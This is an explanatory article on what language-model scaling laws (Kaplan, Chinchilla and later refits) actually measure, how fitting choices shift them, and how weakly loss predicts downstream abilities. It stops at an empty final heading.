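# Loose use of the term "scaling law" and its effect on AI forecasts

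## What is a scaling law, and what did the first ones measure?

In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula that relates a model's prediction error to the model's size, the amount of training data, or the amount of computation used in training. The best-known scaling laws describe language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers found these laws empirically, by training many models of different sizes, plotting their errors and fitting a curve to the points. Developers now use them to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat.

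People now use the term "scaling law" for much more than those formulas. They apply it to the computation a model uses while answering, to later stages of training, and to how fast AI improves from year to year, and they base forecasts on all of these. Some of the newer curves have much less evidence behind them than the originals, and even the original laws established something narrower than many people assume.

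### Tokens, parameters, compute and loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its predictions. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) approximates it as C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 counts the operations for each parameter and token: one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction, and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

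The model error that these laws describe is called the loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss there is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 2.3 if it was one in ten. A model's overall loss is the average over many tokens that it did not train on. The exponential of this average is the perplexity. A loss of 1.95 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

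AI developers still use loss to measure their models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed perplexity (or, equivalently, loss) as a common measure for comparing different developers' models. Two weeks later, Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 work and is now chief science officer at the rival company Anthropic, replied with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). But he also pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good answers and teaches it skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

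Most scaling laws are power laws, relations of the form y = a·x^(−k). Multiplying x by a given factor always shrinks y by the same proportion. With k = 0.076, the value Kaplan and colleagues found for model size, each doubling of the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a − k·log x, the equation of a straight line with slope −k, so a power law looks straight on a graph with two logarithmic axes. The straight line can be misleading, because each equal step to the right may be a tenfold increase in x.

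In a log-linear curve, by contrast, the output rises by a fixed *amount* each time the input is multiplied by a fixed factor, and the graph is a straight line when only the input axis is logarithmic.

### Straight lines before chatbots

Researchers were plotting error against data long before large language models existed. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill tested systems trained on up to a billion words on a word-choice task, and the error appears to have followed a power law. The first broad survey, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), came from the Chinese company Baidu and covered machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The team used roughly fifty years of processor time. They split each dataset into pieces, each about twice the size of the last, searched for the best model at each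 size, and plotted its error on held-out examples.

All four fields showed a straight stretch, but the slopes were far shallower than most theoretical work had predicted. The measured exponents mostly lay between 0.07 and 0.35, rather than the predicted 0.5 or 1. At the exponent for speech recognition, about 0.30, halving the error takes ten times the data. At the exponent for word-level language models, about 0.066, it would take nearly 40,000 times the data, if the line held that far.

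Hestness and colleagues also found that a better architecture (the design of the network) moved the line down without making it steeper. Language models built on two quite different designs had almost exactly the same exponent. The choice of error measure did change the slope. For the same image classifiers, the exponent was 0.31 when only the first guess counted and 0.49 when any of five guesses could be the correct one. An exponent describes how one output changes with one input, and there is no reason to expect it to stay the same if either is replaced.

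The straight stretch also had limits. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the image classifiers did no better than random guessing. Hestness and colleagues expected that, with enough data, error would reach a floor and stop falling, although none of their real applications had reached that point.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, extended the approach from data to model size and compute. They trained transformers, the architecture most language models still use, ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss followed a power law in each quantity when the other two were not limiting it, with exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Ten times the compute, used efficiently, therefore lowered the loss by about 11%. The network's proportions hardly mattered, and a 6-layer model came within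 3% of the loss of a 48-layer one.

Kaplan and colleagues compared these relations to the ideal gas law, which relates the bulk properties of a gas without tracking its molecules. The comparison is a little generous, since physicists can derive the gas law from the motion of molecules and nobody had a derivation for these relations. Kaplan's team acknowledged that without a theory, "it's difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted". Five years later, *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still described the reason for the power law as unclear.

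The formulas that Kaplan and colleagues published could not hold indefinitely. A pure power law approaches zero loss, which is impossible because no one can fully predict what a person will write next. The formulas also contradicted each other at large scales, where the loss predicted from compute fell below the loss that the data curve allowed. The two curves crossed at around 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and Kaplan and colleagues expected the laws to break down there or earlier. That seemed remote in 2020, but by the end of 2021 DeepMind had trained a model, Gopher, with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

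### How to spend ten times the compute

The advice on how to divide compute between model size and data was the first part of the early scaling laws to be overturned. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the amount of data as only C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make the model about five times bigger and train it on about twice as much text. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, and all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

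Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the large language models of the time were far too big for the amount of text they were trained on. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate how best to split compute between model size and training data. First, they traced the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each, which gave a U-shaped loss curve with its minimum at the best size. Third, they fitted a single formula to all the final losses. The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for how the best model size grows with compute, so parameters and data should grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly three when compute grows tenfold.

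They predicted that, on Gopher's budget, a model about a quarter of the size trained on over four times the text would do better. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on every part of a large collection of test texts, and scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. The largest of the nine fixed budgets was nearly 200 times smaller than Chinchilla's, so the prediction held well outside the data behind that estimate. But this was a single comparison, and Chinchilla also used a better optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different mix of text, so the new split between model size and text cannot explain all of the improvement.

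Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is and normally shrinks over a run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. Most of Kaplan's models were also very small. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) adds another cause. Kaplan's team had left out embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into numbers, which is a large share of a tiny model but a negligible share of a big one. Simulating 20 models from the Chinchilla formula, over Kaplan's range of sizes and with Kaplan's way of counting, gives an exponent close to Kaplan's 0.73. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from how each team counted parameters and which range of model sizes it studied.

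This led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Based on the figures in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3 had 1.7 and Gopher about 1. Later models went far above 20, with about 1,875 tokens per parameter for Meta's smallest Llama 3 model. This is consistent with the rule, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed *training* budget, because a small model trained for longer than that is cheaper to run afterwards.

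### The Chinchilla formula

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in their third method is the one people usually mean by "the Chinchilla scaling law":

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by its limited training text. Together, these two terms make up the reducible loss, the part that more parameters or more data could remove.

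The formula gives DeepMind's Gopher a size penalty of about 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.25. For Chinchilla, also from DeepMind, the figures are 0.08 and 0.16. DeepMind had used too much of Gopher's compute to make the model larger and too little to train it on more data, which would have reduced the larger penalty.

Now suppose a developer gets ten times the compute and divides it in the best way. Since C ≈ 6ND, more of one means less of the other, and minimising the loss under that constraint gives

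N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) = C^0.45 and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)) = C^0.55.

With ten times the compute, the model grows by a factor of 2.8 and the data by 3.5. The size penalty shrinks by a factor of 2.8^0.34 ≈ 1.42, and the data penalty by 3.5^0.28, which is also about 1.42. Both penalties, and therefore the reducible loss, fall by about 30%.

The total loss falls much less. At Gopher's budget, the best split leaves a reducible loss of about 0.24 on top of an irreducible loss of 1.69. Ten times the compute lowers the reducible loss to 0.17, a fall of about 30%, but lowers the total from 1.93 to 1.86, a fall of less than 4%. Both percentages are correct, so a writer can make scaling sound powerful or feeble by choosing which one to report. The next tenfold increase removes 30% of the remaining reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute. The formula doesn't predict whether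 a model with a loss of 1.86 is noticeably more useful than one with a loss of 1.93.

The 20-to-1 rule also assumes that α and β are equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows in its derivation that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is constant only under that condition. With the published values, the ratio rises by about a quarter for every tenfold increase in compute. Other teams have replicated the finding that model size and data should grow at roughly the same rate, although *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) casts doubt on the exact coefficients.

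### What the law holds fixed, and what it leaves out

Five numbers summarise over 400 training runs because those runs had a lot in common. All the models were transformers that divided text into tokens in the same way, and each run's learning-rate schedule matched its length. The text came from one mixture, about 55% web pages and 30% books with the rest from news, code and Wikipedia, and none of the fitted runs used it all up. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on two other datasets. The equal split held up well, with an exponent for model size of 0.50 on a different collection of web text and 0.53 on computer code, but this does not show that A, B and E carry over.

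Kaplan and colleagues stated that the constants in their formulas depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning. Their curves crossed at a loss of about 1.7, close to the floor of 1.69 that Hoffmann's team estimated. Because the two teams used different text and different tokens, this match is not evidence that anyone has measured the predictability of English.

A better training recipe, such as a better optimiser or cleaner data, gives a lower loss for the same N and D. The curve itself changes, so the old coefficients are out of date. This matters for forecasting because much of the progress in AI comes from such improvements.

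The formula predicts loss from the number of parameters and tokens. It doesn't predict whether a model can write a program or pass an exam, and Kaplan and colleagues listed the link between loss and useful ability as an open question. It also has no variable for time or money. Forecasting a date therefore requires an assumption about how fast compute will grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a compute-optimal model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens and about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP (over 22,000 times the compute used to train Gopher). The formula doesn't predict whether anyone will pay for that much compute or find that much good text.

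### The scaling hypothesis

A much bolder claim developed alongside these measurements. In 2020, shortly after OpenAI announced GPT-3, the writer Gwern Branwen published its classic statement in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which argues that simple neural networks and learning algorithms will become generally intelligent if they get enough varied data and compute. Branwen's evidence was partly the loss curves, which GPT-3 had extended with no sign of bending, but more of it was GPT-3's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which the curves had not predicted. Branwen did not claim that the curves explained this ability. He sets aside "what real-world capabilities each additional decrement translates into", and asks how anyone could predict which abilities will appear when.

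Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish a weak and a strong version of the hypothesis. The weak version is that loss falls as a power law of compute, which is easy to test because it is false if the curve flattens. The strong version is that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They argue that this version can't be falsified as stated, because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge at which scale. That seems right about the claim in its general form. Forecasters can avoid the problem by naming the ability, the amount of compute and the test in advance, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask for predictions of this kind.

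Even their careful paper misdescribes the exponents of 0.07 to 0.35 as relating loss to *compute*, when Hestness and colleagues had measured how error changed with the size of the training set.

Either the law or the hypothesis could also be true without the other. Loss could keep falling along a perfectly straight line while models remained unable to do some essential kind of thinking. General intelligence could also arrive through better algorithms or reinforcement learning even if the line bent. Good evidence for the law is therefore only weak evidence for the hypothesis, and a disappointing loss curve would not disprove the hypothesis.

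### Five curves with one name

The term "scaling law" now covers at least five kinds of curve. Two plot loss, as the early work did. Two plot a model's score on some test against the compute used for reinforcement learning or for inference (running the finished model, for example letting it reason for longer before it answers). The fifth plots progress against the date. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, follows the best score on an index built from many benchmarks. It also follows the "time horizon" of the evaluator METR, which is the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Unlike compute, the date is not an input that a developer can increase, and a trend over time combines every cause of progress. To separate those causes, Epoch AI needs more data on how much compute each model used.

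| Curve | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Loss against training compute | Operations used in pretraining | Average error in predicting the next token |
| Loss against data | Number of training tokens | Average error in predicting the next token |
| Score against RL compute | Computation spent on reinforcement learning | Score on a set of tasks |
| Score against inference compute | Computation spent on answering | Score on a set of tasks |
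| Ability against date | Calendar date | Capabilities index or time horizon |

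## How sound are the fits behind published scaling laws?

Of the five curves, the two that plot loss have the most evidence behind them, so any weakness in how researchers fit them is probably worse for the other three. To fit a loss curve, researchers have to choose which models to train, which formula to use, and how a program should search for the constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. They often don't report these choices.

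Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, checked 51 papers on scaling for the details that another team would need to repeat the work.

| What the authors provide | Papers, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A law with numbers in it | 45 |
| A description of how they trained the models | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables in the formula | 36 |
| A description of how they evaluated the models | 29 |
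| A description of how they fitted the curve | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| The scores or the saved models | 17 |

Fifteen of the papers don't explain how the authors counted parameters or training compute. Only 13 of the 51 teams trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters, and most stayed below 1 billion. Among the papers that report it, the number of data points behind each law ranges from 4 to several hundred but is usually below 50. The Chinchilla formula has five adjustable constants, so it can fit five points very closely even if it is the wrong formula. More data points make a good fit harder to get by luck, and testing the law on new models is better still. Li and colleagues found that most of the papers report no meaningful test of their law.

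A missing detail doesn't make a law wrong. It matters only if a different choice would have given a different law.

### How each choice moves the curve

Li and colleagues fitted laws to three sets of models, changing one choice at a time. One set was a reconstruction of 245 of the runs behind Chinchilla, another came from an earlier replication, and the third was their own models, which had 12 million to 1 billion parameters. They then compared the optimal model sizes that the laws gave for a given amount of compute.

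The range of models included in the fit had a large effect on the recommended number of training tokens per parameter. Fitting only models with at most 18 tokens per parameter gave a recommended ratio below 18 for budgets above 10^22 FLOP. Fitting only models with at least 22 gave a ratio above 22. The usual rule of thumb is 20, so a team that had never tried ratios near 20 could have arrived at a rule that was higher or lower, depending on which models it trained. Dropping all models above about 100 million parameters also shifted the recommended ratio a lot.

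*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that a scaling law fitted only to models with the same ratio of tokens to parameters predicts poorly at other ratios. Fitted this way, the Chinchilla formula reached an average R² of 0.78 on the held-out models and Kaplan's formula reached 0.50, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

The best learning rate was 0.004 for the smallest models that Li's team trained and 0.001 for the largest. Using one rate for all of them, as a team with little compute might, also changed the fitted law dramatically. A rate of 0.001 gave the tightest fit, but 0.004 gave the law closest to that of Hoffmann and colleagues, so the tightness of a fit is a poor guide to which law to believe.

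Researchers also have to decide which checkpoints, or saved copies of a model, to use in a fit. A single training run can supply many, and including those from the middle of training gives more data points without extra training. Li's team found that this sometimes made the fits steadier and closer to Hoffmann's, but the benefit depended on the other choices.

The fitting program then uses a rule to score how badly a curve misses the points. Squaring the errors gives large misses more weight than taking their absolute size does. The Huber rule, which Hoffmann's team used, squares small errors but not large ones, so a few odd runs can't dominate the fit. Researchers also call the scoring rule a loss function, although it scores the curve and not the language model. Changing the rule made less difference than most other choices, but the recommended amounts of data still varied widely.

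Finally, the program starts from a guess for the constants. It improves the guess step by step and stops when small changes no longer help, which can happen a long way from the best answer. Hoffmann's team therefore tried 4,500 starting points. When Li's team did the same with their own models, they often got the law furthest from Hoffmann's. They got the closest when they started only from the most promising guess. On the reconstructed Chinchilla data, starting from Hoffmann's published constants gave almost the same constants back, even though the full search found a better fit, so a replication that starts from the original answer can seem to confirm it.

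Kaplan's formula for loss in terms of parameters and data did worst. Every fit Li's team tried implied that the best amount of training data was a single data point. The team attributed this partly to how little Kaplan and colleagues reported about their procedure.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

The dispute over how to divide compute between model size and data shows how such choices can mislead a field. Hoffmann's team attributed its disagreement with Kaplan's results to Kaplan's learning-rate schedule. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation by copying Kaplan's setup and correcting one thing at a time. They used 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, two datasets, and over 900 training runs.

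Kaplan's well-known exponent of 0.73, which describes how the best model size grows with compute, already included a correction for batch size (the number of tokens a model processes between parameter updates). Porian and colleagues started by reproducing Kaplan's uncorrected exponent of 0.88.

| Setup | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 |
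| Count the output layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to run length | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune settings for each model size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The output layer turns a model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan's team left it out when counting parameters and compute, so their count missed about 10% of the compute for the larger models in this range and about 90% for the smallest. This made small models look much smaller than they were, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it did.

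Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. In Kaplan's experiments, it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, and the smallest models reached their best stopping point before it ended. The extra tokens they needed to get past warmup exaggerated how much data small compute budgets required, which made the need for data appear to grow more slowly as budgets increased.

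Learning rate decay towards the end of training, Hoffmann's explanation for the gap, accounted for only about 0.03 of it. Tuning the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimiser setting for each model size closed the rest. The resulting law gave an optimal model size within 15% of Chinchilla's for the same compute budget, even though every run used a constant learning rate.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* also tested its explanation on five tiny models, with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embedding parameters gave 0.74 for the same models. Switching from Kaplan's type of schedule to Hoffmann's raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann's explanation required it to fall.

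All these errors shrink as models grow, because the uncounted parameters matter less, a fixed warmup becomes a small part of a long run, and large models are less sensitive to their settings. Developers nevertheless applied Kaplan's exponent to models more than a hundred times larger than those used to fit it.

### Refitting the Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann's team had used three methods to derive its law, and the third, which produced the famous formula, disagreed with the other two. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI investigated this in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the original data, so they extracted it from a chart in Hoffmann's paper, working out each model's loss from the colour of its dot. Of the 245 runs they recovered, they excluded five whose models had very little training data for their size and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

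The table gives the constants Hoffmann's team printed, the more precise values Besiroglu's team found in the paper's source file, and the refitted values. The lower rows apply each set to Gopher's budget of about 6 × 10^23 FLOP and to ten times that budget, with the compute split optimally between model size and training data.

| | Original, rounded | Original, precise | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
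| E (irreducible loss) | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α (exponent for parameters) | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β (exponent for data) | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Loss at Gopher's budget | 1.93 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Loss at ten times that budget | 1.86 | 1.85 | 1.92 |
| Fall in reducible loss | 30% | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve reducible loss | 91 times | 88 times | 49 times |

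The last two rows follow from the exponents alone. With the best split, reducible loss falls as C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β). γ is 0.155 for the precise original values and 0.178 for the refitted ones, so ten times the compute multiplies reducible loss by 10^(−0.155) = 0.70 or 10^(−0.178) = 0.66, respectively.

The refit therefore makes scaling look more effective in relative terms but less effective in absolute terms. Total loss falls by about 0.05 instead of 0.07, because the higher floor leaves less loss to remove. At ten times Gopher's budget, the two versions' loss predictions also differ by 0.07, as much as the whole improvement the original formula predicts.

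The two sets of constants can describe the same experiments despite being so different because, within the range of the data, a lower floor with a slower decline looks almost the same as a higher floor with a faster one. For example, take a model so large that its size penalty is negligible, trained on 100 billion tokens. The original formula gives a floor of 1.69 and a data penalty of 0.30, and the refit gives 1.82 and 0.20, so both add up to about 2.0. Their predictions differ noticeably only with much more data, which is where forecasters want to use them.

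Two mistakes explain the original values. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens, because the formula raises the number of tokens to that power. Hoffmann's team also averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the result so small that the fitting program stopped before reaching the best answer. One of the lead authors confirmed this.

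The early stop also explains why the original uncertainty was far too small. Hoffmann's team gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that sets model size. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had fewer than 500. The refit gives 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.02. For runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, it is still compatible with anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. At 10^26 FLOP, the optimal model could therefore have anywhere from 650 billion to 2 trillion parameters.

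Hoffmann's practical advice held up. The original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refitted one implies about 20, which matches the other two methods and the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* also confirmed the advice in 2025. But anyone who used the original formula to predict a model's loss was using the wrong constants.

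### What a short straight line can hide

Even a perfect fit can only produce a curve that its formula allows. Kaplan's curve for loss against compute was a pure power law with no floor. According to a survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies that leave out the floor find an exponent of about 0.05. With the Chinchilla formula, the reducible loss, which is the part above the floor, falls with an exponent about three times as large. These results don't conflict, because the smaller exponent describes the total loss. Pearce and Song simulated Kaplan's experiment using data from a formula with a floor, and a pure power law still fitted the losses well, with an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069.

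Suppose the refitted Chinchilla formula is exactly right, and a team measures loss falling from 3.00 to 2.60 as compute grows tenfold. A pure power law through those two endpoints stays within about 0.013, or half a percent, of the true curve between them. Besiroglu's team could read losses off the chart only to within about 0.01, so the two curves would be hard to tell apart on data like theirs. But at 10,000 times the starting compute, the true curve reaches 2.05 while the power law reaches 1.70, which is impossible because the formula's floor is 1.82.

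A curve can also bend in ways that neither formula allows. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula made of several power laws joined smoothly together. With one break it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here x is the input, y is the error, a is the floor, d is where the break occurs and f sets how gradual it is. Far below d, the last factor is almost exactly 1, and the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. Far above d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. If the break is sharp, measurements from well below it contain almost no information about c₁ or d, so no fitting method can recover them.

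Caballero's team ran into this limit with a model that learned to add four-digit numbers. Its error began to fall much more steeply at around 415 training examples. Their formula predicted the rest of the curve accurately, but only when the fit included some runs from beyond that break, with at least 720 examples.

The broken power law predicted results beyond the fitted range better than four simpler formulas on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks. But its advantage was much smaller for the loss of language models, which is what the original scaling laws describe. As the training data for five language models grew, a power law with a floor predicted the later losses to within about 0.2%, and the broken power law was only slightly better in most cases. A power law without a floor was off by 0.6% to 1.7%. Breaks are a serious problem when forecasting a specific skill, but including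 a floor matters more when forecasting pretraining loss.

### When extrapolation has worked

The best-known success is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss, which the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor, L(C) = aC^b + c, to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from it, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on some of the company's own code that was not in the training data, and the prediction was highly accurate.

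OpenAI made this forecast in advance, across a factor of 10,000 in compute, which counts against the view that scaling laws are only curve-fitting after the fact. But the conditions were unusually good. The small models spanned a factor of about a million in compute, so OpenAI was extrapolating from a wide range. It had also developed its training methods to behave predictably at different sizes. OpenAI did not publish the constants or the amount of compute, so outsiders can't reuse the law. The result shows that a developer with a consistent recipe can predict its own loss, but not that one curve holds for every developer.

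Smaller public tests have also succeeded. Porian and colleagues used their tuned law to choose the size and settings for a model with about three times the compute of their largest fitted runs, and its loss matched the predicted trend. The loss curves for setups they had not tuned extrapolated poorly.

In October 2026, Lourie, Cho and colleagues published a more demanding test in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They fitted laws to models with only 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. The outcome depended mainly on how many combinations of training settings they had tried at each size. With 4 or 16 combinations, no law was visible. With 64, a law appeared but was imprecise, and with 256 it predicted the larger model accurately. This suggests that much of the disagreement among small studies comes from poor tuning, and that the underlying regularity is real.

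Lourie's team also tried six ways of counting parameters, and all six gave a reasonable law. This is compatible with Pearce and Song's finding that the counting was the main problem, because Lourie's team was predicting loss, while Pearce and Song were estimating the best model size. Loss changes little when a model is somewhat larger or smaller than the best size, so a formula can predict loss well and still lead to a poor allocation of compute.

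Even the carefully tuned laws became unreliable further beyond the data. When Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to separate samples of their small runs, the curves agreed near the data and then spread apart, mainly because each sample gave a different floor. This affected the choice between two transformer designs that differ in where they place their normalization layers. The design that was ahead would eventually be overtaken if each design had its own floor, but would stay ahead if they shared one.

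*Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a newer one on several collections of training runs. On one collection, the Chinchilla formula had an R² of 0.995, but its error far outside the fitted range was about three times its error inside (2.46 against 0.77). The newer formula nearly halved the error inside the range, to 0.41, but barely reduced the error far outside it, to 2.32. When both were fitted to a sparser selection of runs, the newer formula's error far outside the range was 1.57, against 9.82 for the Chinchilla formula. A better formula can evidently help a lot, but a high R² is little evidence that a formula will be accurate far outside the fitted range.

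A broader argument for trusting scaling laws is that the relation between loss and compute has stayed useful through changes in architecture, numerical precision and hardware, as Lu (2026) points out in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*. His explanation is that the C in the formula is best understood as "logical compute", the amount of calculation that a standard version of the model would require, however engineers carry it out. A faster chip or a less precise number format reduces the resources that calculation takes without changing the law.

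The argument is convincing for hardware, since a multiplication gives practically the same result on any chip. It is weaker for architecture, and Lu fits no new curves. In *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) reviewed over 50 studies and concluded that the laws do not always hold for other architectures and training methods. One of their examples is the mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The best versions match an ordinary transformer's results with as little as a fortieth of the compute, but some gain less and less as they grow. The general shape of the curve seems to hold across architectures, but the constants have to be measured again for each new design. Lu hypothesizes that similar laws may hold for reinforcement learning and inference, but says researchers have not agreed on a formula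 for either.

### Five checks for a claimed law

These successes and failures suggest five things to look for whenever someone claims that a scaling law exists.

1. A named input, with the method of counting it. "Model size" gave Pearce and Song an exponent of 0.49 or 0.74 for the same five models.
2. A named output, such as loss on a specified collection of text. "Performance" or "intelligence" is not enough.
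3. A formula with its constants and their uncertainty, including whether it has a floor.
4. The range of the data, from the smallest run to the largest, and the ratios of tokens to parameters that it covers.
5. A test on data outside the fit, preferably a prediction that the researchers made before the larger run finished.

Kaplan's rule for dividing compute passed the first four checks reasonably well but failed the fifth, when Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 passed the fifth check, although the company did not publish the constants. The statement that "AI follows scaling laws" fails the first check because it names no input, and no experiment could show it to be wrong.

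## Does lower loss predict what a model can do?

Most people want to know whether a model can answer a question, write a working program or prove a theorem, not what its loss is. Researchers call tests of such abilities downstream tasks. Forecasting a downstream score from training compute requires predicting the loss from the compute and then the score from the loss. The original scaling laws cover only the first step, so OpenAI's accurate forecast of GPT-4's loss was not enough to predict what GPT-4 could do.

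### How often scores follow the loss

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often the step from loss to score works. They reused results from Samir Gadre and colleagues, who in 2024 had trained models of different sizes on several large collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. For each task, Lourie's team looked at whether the scores followed a simple curve such as

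y = a·e^(cx) + b

Here y is the score, x is the loss on a fixed set of held-out text, and a, b and c are constants for that task. Plotting y against e^(cx) turns this curve into a straight line, which is easy to extend to better models. A task counted as predictable if its points lay close to such a line. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) met this standard.

The other 28 tasks did not scale predictably. On some, scores got worse as the loss improved, and on others they changed direction partway. Some tasks showed no trend, or one too noisy to use. Others showed "breakthrough" scaling, where scores follow an S-shaped curve. Such a curve is nearly flat at first, so it is hard to predict from the early points when scores will rise or how far.

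Lourie and colleagues give no numerical cut-off for how close to the line is close enough, so the 39% depends partly on their judgement. The tasks were ordinary, though, and many are standard in the field. Gadre's team had drawn a much more optimistic conclusion from the same experiments in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Gadre's team mainly predicted an average over many tasks, and averaging hides irregular results on individual tasks. A forecaster can't rely on that average to predict one particular ability.

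Scores on the same task can also follow different trends in different projects. Lourie's team compared Gadre's results with those of another project, using 200 saved models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Gadre's scores changed direction as loss fell, while the other project's followed a clean curve. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the other project's models showed no trend, but only because their losses covered too narrow a range. The projects used different prompts and model designs, and sometimes a different number of answer choices. On another task, SIQA, the testing software used for at least some of Gadre's results marked the wrong answers as correct.

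Some of these failures look fixable. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice, and point out that neural networks were also very hard to train until researchers learned how to do it reliably. Their data came from only two projects, which may share biases. Poor tuning may also have caused some of the failures, since Lourie and colleagues write in their 2026 work on small models that downstream laws inherit the tuning problems of loss curves and add more. The 39% figure is a good reason not to assume that a given task will follow the loss, but it could change with better methods or broader data.

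### Do abilities appear suddenly?

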